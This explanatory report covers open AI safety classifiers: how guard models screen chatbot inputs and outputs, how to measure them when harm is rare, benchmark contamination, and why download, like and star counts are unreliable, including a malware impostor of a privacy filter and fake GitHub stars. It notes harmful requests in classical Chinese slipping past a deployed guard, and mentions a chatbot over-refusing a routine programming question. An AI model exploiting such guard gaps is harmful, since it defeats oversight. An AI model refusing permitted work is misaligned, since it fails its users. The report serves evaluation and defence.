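# Popularity, Validation and the Adoption of Open AI Safety Tools

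## What are open safety classifiers, and what would make one reliable?

A safety classifier is a model that labels text or images as acceptable or harmful, so that a larger system can block, flag or pass them. Chatbots, forums and image services depend on these models because human moderators can review only a small fraction of the traffic. A safety classifier is open when anyone can download and run the trained model. People usually download it from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where developers publish models. Each model there normally has a model card, a page where its developer describes its training, tests, intended uses and limits.

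The same page shows a count of recent downloads and a count of likes. A developer who needs a filter quickly sees those numbers and the maker's name first, and may well choose the tool because of them, though a permissive licence, a low running cost or a colleague's advice could explain the choice equally well. The developer needs to know whether the numbers predict how well the tool will work in a product. Experience alone is slow to correct a bad choice, because nothing alerts the developer when a filter misses a harmful message, and a week of missed messages can look the same as a week with few harmful ones.

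### The tools and their makers

The newer text tools are mostly guard models, which screen a language model's inputs and outputs. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta established the basic design in *Llama Guard*. They trained a general-purpose language model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough guide to its running cost) to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", to list the categories of harm involved. The possible categories are listed in the instructions the model receives with the conversation, so a developer can try a different list without retraining the model.

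Google described its own guard in *ShieldGemma* (2024). *WildGuard*, by Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, added a separate judgement of whether the chatbot refused. A harm label can't show this, because a chatbot that refuses a routine programming question such as "How to kill a Python process?" has produced nothing harmful but has still failed its user. *Granite Guardian*, by Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), extended IBM's guard to detect answers that contradict the retrieved documents they are meant to be based on. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, added a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe for content whose harmfulness depends on the setting. The model in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) has no fixed policy and instead reasons to a verdict from a policy the developer writes.

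| Guard model | Maker | First published | Parameters (billions) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | 2023 | 7 (first version), 12 (version 4) | Safe or unsafe, with categories |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 2024 | 7 | Harmful prompt, harmful response, refusal |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2024 | 2, 9, 27 | Probability for each type of harm |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | 2024 | 2, 8 | Yes or no for a chosen risk, with confidence |
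| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 2025 | 0.6, 4, 8 | Safe, controversial or unsafe |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 2025 | 20, 120 | Verdict under the developer's policy, with reasoning |

Most of these classifiers are families of models, so one well-known name can cover several models that behave differently. Llama Guard had reached its fourth version by April 2025, and Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computer, lists a Granite Guardian 4.1 from April 2026. Some firms also rent out hosted copies, such as Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b*, which developers can use without downloading anything.

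Image filters for sexual content can be much simpler. Falconsai trained *nsfw_image_detection* on about 80,000 of its own images to sort pictures into "normal" and "nsfw" (not safe for work). Google added image classification with *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), and Llama Guard 4 accepts text and images together.

Detectors of personal data do a different job. OpenAI's Privacy Filter marks text in eight categories, including private names, phone numbers, account numbers and secrets such as passwords, so that software can replace it with placeholders before anyone stores or shares the document. Errors either leave personal data exposed or remove text that should have stayed.

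These tools do not share a common definition of harm. Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics. According to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, Llama Guard 4 covers specialised financial, medical or legal advice and false information about voting procedures. ShieldGemma has no category for any of these. Two guards can therefore disagree about a message while each applies its own policy correctly. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) gives this as the reason for not scoring its own models directly against several well-known guards.

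### One message through a guarded chatbot

Inan and colleagues illustrate their guard model with an exchange that shows where a guard sits in a product. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America. The product first sends the question to the guard for an input check. The question is harmless, so the guard returns "safe" and the product forwards the question to the language model, which replies that the user should go to the zoo and steal one. The product holds this reply back and sends it, together with the question, to the guard for an output check. This time the guard returns "unsafe" and the code for criminal planning.

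At this point the guard has only produced a label, and nothing has reached the user. The product's own code must act on the label by showing a stock refusal, generating another answer, passing the case to a person, or just recording it. OpenAI leaves that choice to the developer, who can also do nothing.

A product can also run one check without the other. An input check blocks a bad request before the language model answers. An output check gives the language model a chance to handle a bad request well, and the product blocks the answer only if it is harmful. Most guards need the complete text, which is a problem for long answers because chatbots display words as they produce them. One variant of Qwen3Guard therefore labels the answer piece by piece while the language model is still writing.

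Large services often run a classifier that uses little compute before one that uses more. OpenAI uses small, fast models to flag content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and has a slower reasoning model review only what they flag.

### Measuring a classifier when harm is rare

Compare a classifier's labels with the correct ones and every item falls into one of four groups. A true positive is harmful and flagged, a false negative harmful and missed, a false positive harmless and flagged, a true negative harmless and passed. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

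- Recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)
- False positive rate, the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)
- Precision, the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) explains that a classifier with high precision can still miss most of the harm, and one with high recall can still raise many false alarms.

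Many classifiers derive their label from a score. ShieldGemma's score compares how likely the model is to answer "Yes, this breaks the rule" with how likely it is to answer "No". The system flags items that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. A recall figure therefore means little on its own, since a filter that flags everything has perfect recall.

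Precision depends on one more quantity, which belongs to the traffic and not to the classifier. This is prevalence, the share of all incoming items that are harmful. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the relation, which in words is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all traffic that is harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that is harmless and flagged.

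When harmful content is rare, even a classifier with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI. At that rate, a million prompts would include 400 involving self-harm. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 360 of them, along with 9,996 of the 999,600 other prompts. Its precision would be 360 out of 10,356, or about 3.5%, which means about 28 false alarms for every real case it caught.

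On a test set in which half the items are harmful, the same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of 98.9%. Real test sets have similar proportions. For example, *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) uses a set of 79,331 items from four public datasets, and 54.7% of the items count as unsafe. An adopter can learn almost nothing about precision in use from precision on such a set. Recall and the false positive rate are more likely to hold in use, provided the harmful and harmless items there resemble those in the test set. The adopter can then use the formula to estimate precision from these two rates and a local estimate of prevalence.

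The formula can also show how accurate a classifier must be for a given share of its flags to be right. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools that predict violent crime, calculates that at a prevalence of 1%, recall must be 99 times the false positive rate for half of all flags to be right. At a prevalence of 0.04%, the required ratio is about 2,500, so a classifier with 90% recall could wrongly flag only about one in every 2,800 harmless prompts.

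Whether a precision of 3.5% is acceptable depends on how the flags are used. It would be far too low if each flag closed an account. But the classifier might work well as a first-stage filter, because it would send only about 1% of the traffic to a more careful model while keeping nine-tenths of the harmful content.

Accuracy, the share of all items that a classifier labels correctly, hides all of this. The imaginary classifier labels 99.0% of the prompts correctly, but a program that never flags anything would label 99.96% of them correctly while missing every case of self-harm.

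### Reliability, shift and contamination

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the term "operating point" for a guardrail's recall and false positive rate at a fixed threshold, which is the performance an adopter gets. A safety classifier is reliable if its operating point at a stated threshold holds steady over time on the adopter's own traffic.

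A high average over public benchmarks does not meet this standard, because the benchmarks don't use the adopter's own traffic. *ShieldGemma* reports an "optimal F1", which combines precision and recall at whichever threshold gives the highest score. This doesn't meet the standard either, because an adopter has to fix the threshold before knowing which future messages are harmful.

Distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use, is the main reason good scores fail to carry over. In *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2023) expect a model to perform as it did in validation if live data match the training data, but warn that performance can collapse if the data change. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) distinguishes shifts in the inputs from shifts in the labels. Markov and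 colleagues encountered a shift in inputs at OpenAI, where users' prompts were usually much longer than the snippets in public datasets, which often came from Wikipedia or Twitter. They also give an example that fits a shift in labels. Their policy counts "I will kill you" as violent content, but the correct label may change if the line is from a piece of fiction, so a writing app and a messaging app could need opposite labels for the same words.

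Some developers disclose their classifiers' limits. IBM, for example, says it trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English and warns that any risk definition a user adds will need testing.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, and it makes test scores unreliable. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both score 92%, one by reasoning and the other by having seen the answer key. The score alone cannot distinguish them. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a small guard model, reports an overlap of 21.3% between the model's training data and the prompts of one public safety benchmark, including 176 substantive word-for-word matches among 1,964 prompts. The scan probably missed some overlap, since it found 27.1% for a Russian test set but only 0.07% for an English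 set translated from the same original items.

Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping a test set private prevents little besides direct copying. They list four other ways a model can gain an advantage: it may have trained on the documents behind the questions, on later facts that settle them, or on so many similar items that new ones pose no challenge, or it may look up the answers during the test. Training on similar items is probably the greater worry for an ordinary safety classifier, which cannot search the web. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Granite Guardian all learned partly from prompts in Anthropic's published harmlessness data, so a new benchmark in the same style would favor all of them.

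### Who ran the test

A classifier can have more than one kind of evaluation. The maker's own test comes first and is often the only one on the model card. Makers know their policy best and can test exactly what they meant to build. But they tend to draw training and test items from one pool, so the test involves hardly any distribution shift. Inan and colleagues split their data at random, three to one, and Google split 15,000 examples into 10,500 for training and 4,500 for testing. Makers also vary in how much they disclose. Meta tested Llama Guard 4 on an in-house test set and left out competitors because, it said, they follow different policies. Falconsai gives an accuracy figure for its image filter but no recall or false positive rate.

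A test by a rival has the opposite bias. The Qwen team compared Qwen3Guard with Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, and had reason to favor its own model but not the others. Qwen3Guard can treat "controversial" items as either unsafe or safe. The team's averages use whichever setting scored higher on each benchmark, whereas a product has to pick a setting beforehand.

Independent validation of a classifier requires testers with no stake in the result and data that the classifier's makers neither chose nor trained on. Harsh and colleagues, who work at the company Domyn, come close because none of the 14 guards they tested is Domyn's. But their datasets are public, so any of the guards' makers could have trained on them.

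Monitoring in use is the only one of these that observes the adopter's own traffic as it changes. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard that the security company Sangfor ran in production from April to June 2026 while a second system checked for threats getting past it. Those threats included harmful requests in classical Chinese and requests for help with gambling, a category the guard did not yet cover. This arrangement reveals only the misses that the second system can recognise. Labelling a random sample of all traffic avoids that blind spot, but finding rare harms this way takes a lot of labelling. With self-harm at 0.04%, a sample of 10,000 messages would contain about four cases.

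### Popularity signals

A popularity signal is a visible sign of attention or use. On model hubs and code-sharing sites, the signals are downloads, likes and stars. Others include social media posts and shares, press coverage, and the prestige of the conference or journal that published the paper behind a tool. The maker's name often works the same way. A tool can have all of these without anyone having measured its recall. Falconsai's image filter shows about 6.2 million downloads in a month, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* shows about 5,600. This gap is not evidence of which does its job better, because the two do different jobs and OpenAI's model needs a data-centre chip to run.

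Comparing popularity with quality across many tools requires a rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two rankings of the same items agree. It is 1 if ranking the classifiers by downloads gives the same order as ranking them by quality, -1 if the orders are exactly reversed, and near 0 if knowing a tool's place in one ranking doesn't help predict its place in the other.

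## What do downloads, likes and stars count, and how easily are they faked?

Hugging Face picks a "query file" for each kind of model and counts requests for that file as downloads, according to its *Models Download Stats*. A model's repository, a shared folder, usually holds several files, so counting requests for all of them would count the same visitor many times. The default query file is a small settings file, usually config.json, which software normally reads before it loads the model. The makers of a software library can register a different file for the models that run on it. GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers, is an exception. Every GGUF file counts, so someone who copies a whole repository of them adds several downloads at once.

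The rule counts each GET or HEAD web request for the file as one download. A GET request fetches the file, while a HEAD request fetches only details about it, such as its size. Programs often use HEAD requests to check whether their saved copy is up to date, so a server that already has the model on disk can add to the count without downloading it again.

Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more strictly than model downloads. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, all the files that one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes count as a single download. The company describes no such grouping for models.

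The download count on a model's page covers the last 30 days, so it can fall. In the forum thread *Model download statistics*, someone collecting daily figures for an academic project asked why the count for one of OpenAI's speech models had dropped overnight, and learned that the all-time total is a separate number. Users in another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, reported that this total had also fallen, and nobody outside the company hosting the models could tell whether the drops were corrections or faults.

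### Machines that download

Much of the download traffic comes from software running on a schedule. Programmers commonly test every change to their code on a fresh machine, which downloads whatever it needs and then shuts down. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Its automated tests keep downloading OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. Online services also add to the count when they start extra servers to meet demand or replace ones that fail, because a new server with an empty disk has to download the model again.

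Hugging Face's own systems have added to the count too. In *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why a private model showed about 11 downloads when its owner had only looked at the page. The reply confirmed that the page's hosted demo was loading the model and that each load raised the count. The count can also be too low. A reply in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero* explains that a model without a recognised query file can look unused however many people fetch it.

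An invented example shows how much the rules matter. For a month, a company runs a safety classifier on 40 servers that each restart daily and fetch the model again. In the same month, 1,000 developers each fetch a rival classifier once and keep the copy.

| Way of counting | Company's classifier | Developers' classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Figure on the model page, first 30 days | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| One download per user per day, first 30 days | 30 | 1,000 |
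| Separate users, first 30 days | 1 | 1,000 |
| Figure on the model page, next 30 days | 1,200 | 0 |

The page would put the company's classifier ahead, although only one customer chose it. A month later the rival would appear unused, even if all 1,000 developers were still running it. The middle rows assume that Hugging Face can recognise the 40 servers as one user, which it can't always do.

The download count is a poor guide both to how many people chose a tool and to how heavily they use it. The lower counts are not necessarily more accurate, because the company's servers might screen millions of messages a day, while most of the developers might have tried the rival for an afternoon and then stopped using it. If the company's engineers saved a copy of the model on their own network, its 1,200 downloads would disappear without any change in use.

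### Likes, stars, trending lists and packages

A like on Hugging Face is one click from one registered account. Users can like a model without downloading it, and the total carries over from month to month. An account can have many downloads but few followers. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) identifies Jonatas Grosman, who adapts speech recognition models, as the hub's most downloaded individual, with barely 300 followers.

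Stars are the equivalent on GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code. According to *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2026), people give stars to bookmark a project, to recommend it to their followers, or just to encourage its maintainer. Someone who stars a project as a bookmark may be planning to try the code but not have used it yet.

Hugging Face and GitHub both list trending projects. Hugging Face gives each model a "trendingScore", but the forum thread on download statistics doesn't include a formula in its description of the data fields. GitHub combines several factors to rank projects, and Shen and colleagues report a general suspicion that stars are a key one. Developers can't tell from either list how much of a project's position comes from use and how much from clicks.

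Many safety tools also depend on ordinary software packages, which Python programmers get from the Python Package Index (PyPI). PyPI logs the time of each download, the package version and the program that made the request. Researchers can use the program to identify known bots, many of which maintain mirrors (complete copies of the index that speed up downloads in other parts of the world). Shen and colleagues exclude the known bots and count the remaining downloads as human, though some of these come from automated builds that use the same installer as a person would.

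### A few publishers have most of the downloads

As of 1 October 2025, the 50 most downloaded publishers had 3.4% of the hub's 2.1 million models and 36.5 billion of its 45.4 billion downloads, or 80.2%. The 1,000 most downloaded models, fewer than one in 2,000, had 77.9% of downloads.

Size explains part of this. Among the top publishers' models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters accounted for 92.5% of downloads. Small models run on cheap hardware, and programmers can build them into products that start up constantly. Most of the guard models in use have a billion parameters or more, so they tend to get fewer downloads than smaller models like Falconsai's image filter, the seventh most downloaded model on the hub.

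Models from before 2023 also account for a disproportionate share of downloads, which Longpre and colleagues attribute to outdated software that keeps loading them without any meaningful use. Google ranked first among publishers, and 64% of its downloads were of BERT, a family of text models it first released in 2018.

Some downloads reflect demand for a different product. CompVis, the research group in 31st place, owes its popularity to a safety checker for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Programs that run the generator may download the checker along with it. If so, the count reflects demand for the generator and is weak evidence of what anyone thinks of the checker.

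A few safety tools get most of the downloads, and most of the others have counts so low that one company can noticeably change them. If one company's servers fetched a model 187 times a day, that model would match the monthly count of the larger gpt-oss-safeguard. A difference between two guard models with a few thousand downloads each may therefore reflect how often a few companies restart their servers.

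### The fake Privacy Filter

OpenAI released Privacy Filter, its detector of personal data, in April 2026. On 7 May, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found that a Hugging Face repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter was an impostor carrying malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. Even a developer who read the card carefully would have seen an accurate description of a real safety tool.

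The fake repository reached first place on the trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. It averaged almost four downloads a second. HiddenLayer concluded that the numbers were "almost certainly" inflated to make the repository look legitimate.

The evidence of faking is strongest for the likes, because each one comes from a named account. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had usernames made up of a first name, a last name and digits, and 153 had usernames made up of an adjective, a noun and digits. Only ten fitted neither pattern. Some of the suspect accounts also followed a user who had uploaded six other repositories on 24 April, all containing nearly identical malware.

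HiddenLayer published no such breakdown for the downloads, and an outsider could hardly make one, since Hugging Face does not show who downloaded a model. Inflation is plausible, though, because a HEAD request counts as a download, so a simple script can generate many downloads without transferring the model. Some of the 244,000 presumably came from real people who saw the repository on the trending list. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, also reported the suspected inflation, but its account relies on HiddenLayer's.

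Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. By then it had spent time at the top of the list where developers look for new tools, and its numbers were far higher than those of most genuine guards. The case shows that someone with no product can acquire all the popularity signals on the page within a day. It does not show that popular classifiers are usually bad, since the fake was not a working alternative to OpenAI's model.

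### Fake stars on GitHub

Stars are easier to investigate than downloads because GitHub publicly shows which account gave each star and when. Shen and colleagues report that fake stars sell for as little as ten cents each. For an experiment, they bought 50 stars for each of 25 new Python projects from an online shop. The shop delivered the stars over a few days from accounts that had all been opened at about the same time.

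He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, looked for such purchases across the whole site. They searched a public archive of GitHub activity with 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. Their program, StarScout, looks for two patterns:

- **Low activity.** An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and never does anything else.
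- **Lockstep.** A group of at least 50 accounts stars the same set of at least 10 repositories, and every repository in the set gets stars from at least half the group within some 30-day period.

A seller can give its accounts realistic names and histories, but to deliver stars on time it must either open throwaway accounts or keep reusing the same ones. To detect reused accounts acting in lockstep, the team used an algorithm that Facebook had deployed against fake likes.

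Both patterns can catch innocent users, such as someone who joins GitHub, stars a friend's project and loses interest. Sellers' accounts also star famous projects to look normal, so a few fake stars don't prove that a project's owner bought any. He et al. therefore identified a repository as having run a campaign only if suspected fakes made up more than 10% of all the stars it had ever received and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up over half of that month's total.

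The paper was first titled *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, but a later version, with data to the end of 2024, raised the count to 6.0 million. The stricter test left 3.81 million of those stars, given to 18,617 repositories by about 301,000 accounts. Suspected fakes were less than 2% of all stars in the archive, but buyers concentrated them in relatively few repositories. At the peak in July 2024, one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had run a fake-star campaign.

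He and colleagues tested StarScout on a malware operation that other researchers had already exposed. It found 688 of the 847 repositories involved, a recall of 81%. Precision was harder to measure because nobody has a list of genuine stars, so the team checked how many of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub. About 90% had, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. That is good evidence that the flagged group is unusual, though GitHub also removes repositories for other reasons, such as copyright. The team notes that even if StarScout were right 99% of the time, it would wrongly flag about 180 repositories, and they advise against punishing anyone on its evidence alone.

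Most of the repositories that had disappeared had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the team infers that they were probably malware. Of the repositories still online that the team examined, about 17% were AI projects, the largest group apart from spam. Many of these were code for academic papers or products from start-ups. Start-ups have a motive to fake stars, since some investors treat them as a sign that a product is viable.

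Buying stars seems to bring little lasting attention. In He and colleagues' statistical model, a 1% rise in a project's fake stars was associated with a 0.07% rise in real stars the next month and a 0.03% rise the month after. After that, the association was slightly negative. A 1% rise in real stars was associated with a 0.36% rise in further real stars the next month, about five times the figure for fake stars. The team warns that these are correlations. A careless maintainer may both buy stars and neglect the project, and the neglect could be what drives people away.

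Only 78 of the repositories with fake-star campaigns appeared in an archive of GitHub's trending list, although the archive covers just five programming languages. GitHub's trending formula apparently excluded fakes better than Hugging Face's did in May 2026.

The practice has continued since the study. On 1 December 2026, the security company JFrog reported a network of 1,559 GitHub repositories that promoted fake game cheats and malware. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026), the accounts behind them had traded about 340,000 stars among themselves, roughly 200 per repository, so they did not need to buy stars. The 1,557 accounts dated from mid-November, and the repositories were days old. On Hugging Face, the same network used 175 older accounts, some of which the attackers appear to have hijacked, so a rule that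 trusts established accounts would not have flagged them.

The lockstep test looks for patterns like this ring. But StarScout analyses six months of data at a time, and its makers envisage adding new data every quarter, so a developer who found one of these repositories in its first week would have seen 200 stars and no warning.

### What cleaning can and cannot remove

Despite all this, researchers have good reasons to keep using these counts. They are free and public, and they cover millions of projects in the same way, while the alternatives tend to be private or narrow. Longpre and colleagues rejected data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, because its users and selection of models are too limited. They call downloads, once cleaned, "by far the most reliable metric" of adoption. Four of the paper's nine authors work at Hugging Face, which gives them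 a stake in that judgement but also access to records that nobody else has.

Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day and drop models with fewer than 200 downloads. This leaves 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025, about a twentieth of the 45.4 billion that the public counters showed about a month later. The excluded models had only 2.4% of the downloads, so if the two totals are otherwise comparable, nearly all of the difference must come from repeat requests.

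For their rankings, Longpre and colleagues go further and count only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. This excludes downloads by forgotten software that keeps loading old models, but also downloads by people who deliberately keep using an old model because it works. Falconsai's image filter, seventh by raw downloads, is not in the top ten of the cleaned ranking. The ranking alone doesn't show whether automated downloads had inflated the filter's raw count or the filter became popular after its first year.

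In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) instead look for sudden spikes, removing days when a model's downloads fall far outside their usual daily range. This method would catch a burst like the fake Privacy Filter's if the model had a longer history for comparison. It would miss a few hundred fake downloads added every day from the start, and it could remove a real surge, such as the week after a launch. Lambert and Brand applied it only to data up to July 2025 and used unfiltered counts after that.

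Lambert and Brand defend downloads mainly by arguing that other evidence of use agrees with the download counts. This holds for the broad trend they study, the shift from American to Chinese language models, which also appears in OpenRouter's data. It is less convincing for individual makers, because Alibaba's Qwen models lead by a wide margin in downloads while DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter. Anyone choosing between two guards needs to compare individual tools, and Lambert and Brand deliberately excluded small specialised models such as classifiers because these can dominate download numbers.

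Filtering out known bots does not remove all automated downloads. In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues used a script to download randomly chosen Python packages repeatedly, which raised the median count from about 20 to 100. The script was not on the list of known bots, so its downloads were counted as human.

Filtering also can't recover downloads that the counter never recorded. Lambert and Brand note that a large deployment may download a model once and then run it from a local copy for months, and that cloud services often store their own copies. Some users get their models from other hubs. The counter could miss many downloads of guard models, since Cloudflare and Ollama also host copies.

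The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, warns on its project dashboard that star counts "can be artificially inflated". Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot suggest in *On the Suitability of Hugging Face Hub for Empirical Studies* that researchers use several measures, including how often people run a model through Hugging Face's own service. He et al. would like GitHub to give more weight to stars from developers who use the code.

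A developer comparing safety classifiers currently has only the raw figures. Counting one download per user per day requires Hugging Face's internal logs, so Longpre and colleagues' public dashboard uses the less precise public counts.

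## Do people choose tools because they are popular?

Download counts don't show why people downloaded a tool. People may have chosen it for its quality, price or size, or because its count was already high. To isolate the effect of the count, researchers have to show the counts to some people, hide them from others and keep everything else the same.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could play a song, rate it and then download it for free. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part in two experiments, most of them from a website popular with teenagers and young adults.

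The site assigned visitors at random. A fifth of them joined an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were divided equally among eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, so the team could check whether each of the 48 songs did equally well in all eight.

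A song's share of the downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that chose independently. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than in that group. The download counts changed which songs people took but hardly affected how many they took. Visitors averaged 1.2 downloads with counts and 1.1 without in the first experiment, and 1.4 and 1.5 in the second.

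Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. A download ranking from one world would therefore have been a fairly good guide to the best and worst songs, but not to those in between. A developer comparing several decent classifiers is choosing from that middle range. The measure also suits songs better than software, because a song that people like is arguably a good song, while a classifier that people like may still miss half the harmful content.

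The two experiments laid out the songs differently. The first showed them in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. The second listed them in one column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song came first. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second experiment, so a sorted list may influence people more than a number alone. This comparison is weaker than the others because the site did not randomly assign visitors to the two experiments, and the second drew twice the proportion of women. Still, developers often see sorted lists. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning From the Best*, a study of popular models on Hugging Face, that users can sort search results by downloads or likes.

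False popularity counts can also influence what people choose. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' true popularity ranking. Over time, most songs' false popularity became real.

### Why copying can be rational

People who choose a tool because it is popular may have a good reason. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) examines how people choose when they can see what others chose but not why. An informational cascade begins when a person's best option is to copy those who chose before them, whatever their own information suggests.

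Suppose that guard A is better than guard B for everyone, and that developers choose between them one after another. Each developer runs a small trial, which points to the better guard 70% of the time. Developers see earlier developers' choices but not their trial results, and they toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

1. The first developer follows their own trial and picks A 70% of the time.
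2. The second can work out the first developer's trial result from the choice. If the second trial agrees with it, the second developer makes the same choice. If not, the two results cancel out and the second developer tosses a coin.
3. Both therefore pick A with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 59.5%, and both pick B with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they split.
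4. After a split, the evidence is balanced and the third developer starts afresh. After two matching choices, the third developer copies them even if their own trial disagrees, and so does everyone who follows.

The process restarts after every split, so the crowd always settles eventually. It settles on the wrong guard with probability 19.5 / (59.5 + 19.5), or 24.7%.

The third developer has good reason to copy. If the first two picked the same guard and the third developer's own trial points to the other, the first two are still right 56.7% of the time. Overall, a late developer who copies is right 75.3% of the time, compared with 70% for one who relies on their own trial.

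However, the group does much worse than it could. If 11 developers published their trial results and went with the majority, they would be right 92% of the time. In a cascade, the choices made after the first matching pair don't reveal developers' own trial results, so a guard with 10,000 adopters has no more evidence behind it than a guard with two. The group also errs more often when private trials are weaker, settling on the wrong guard 37% of the time if trials are right 60% of the time. Trials of safety classifiers may often be weak, because a short trial contains few examples of rare harms.

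Bikhchandani and colleagues also use cascades to explain why mass behaviour can be fragile. In this example, publishing a single trial that favoured B would end a cascade on A, even if that trial were no more accurate than each developer's private one, because the next developer whose own trial favoured B would choose B.

Real choices are more complicated. Download counts include automated downloads as well as those made by people, and a guard that suits a children's forum may be wrong for a medical chatbot, so a tool's popularity may not show whether it suits a particular developer's use. Many developers probably don't run a trial at all, in which case popularity is even weaker evidence than in the example.

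### What developers say they do

For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use and publish models on Hugging Face. Almost all stressed popularity. One said that a model with many downloads "could be a good start point to try", and another thought that popular models are usually well maintained and that popularity can indicate quality.

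But the interviewees used popularity mostly to choose which models to try. They described downloading a few candidates, adapting them to their own task, testing them and comparing the results. They had reason to test, since nine of the 12 had found that models often performed differently from what their makers claimed. Jiang and colleagues recruited these experienced users from among the hub's most active contributors. Someone adding a filter to a small product may have neither the skill nor the labelled data for such a comparison.

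In a larger survey, reported in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, Borges and Valente (2018) asked developers whether they considered a project's number of GitHub stars before using or contributing to it. Of the 777 who answered, 73% said yes and 23.3% said no. About a quarter of those who said yes said stars had a high influence on them, and somewhat more called stars one factor among several. The 73% figure is probably too high for developers in general, because everyone in the sample had recently starred one of GitHub's 5,000 most-starred projects. It also covers contributing to projects, not only using them.

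People may not choose tools the way they say they do. Mujahid, Abdalkareem and Shihab (2022), in *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?*, studied both stated preferences and actual use on npm, the main source of JavaScript packages. They asked 118 developers to rate 17 factors from 1 to 5. Documentation came first (4.64), followed by downloads (4.30), stars (3.97) and freedom from vulnerabilities (3.70). Then, among packages that more than 100 others depend on, they compared the most used fifth with the least used fifth. Downloads distinguished the two groups best, followed by stars. Documentation, which they measured crudely by the length of the introductory file, came sixth.

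Packages with many downloads may be widely used by other packages because that use raises their download counts, rather than because developers choose packages with high counts. When someone installs a package, the installer usually downloads every other package it depends on. A package that many others use will therefore have many downloads even if nobody looked at its count.

The study closest to safety tools is *A Qualitative Study on Developers' Security Library Decisions* (2018), for which Groeber, Schrader and colleagues interviewed 20 professional developers who had recently chosen a software library that affects security or privacy. Fourteen looked for a large user base, and 14 said they had considered no alternatives. Only four mentioned looking for audits, code reviews or certifications. Most trusted the open-source community to find problems, and one assumed that other users would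 "monitor this for me". Yet none mentioned ever reviewing open-source code themselves.

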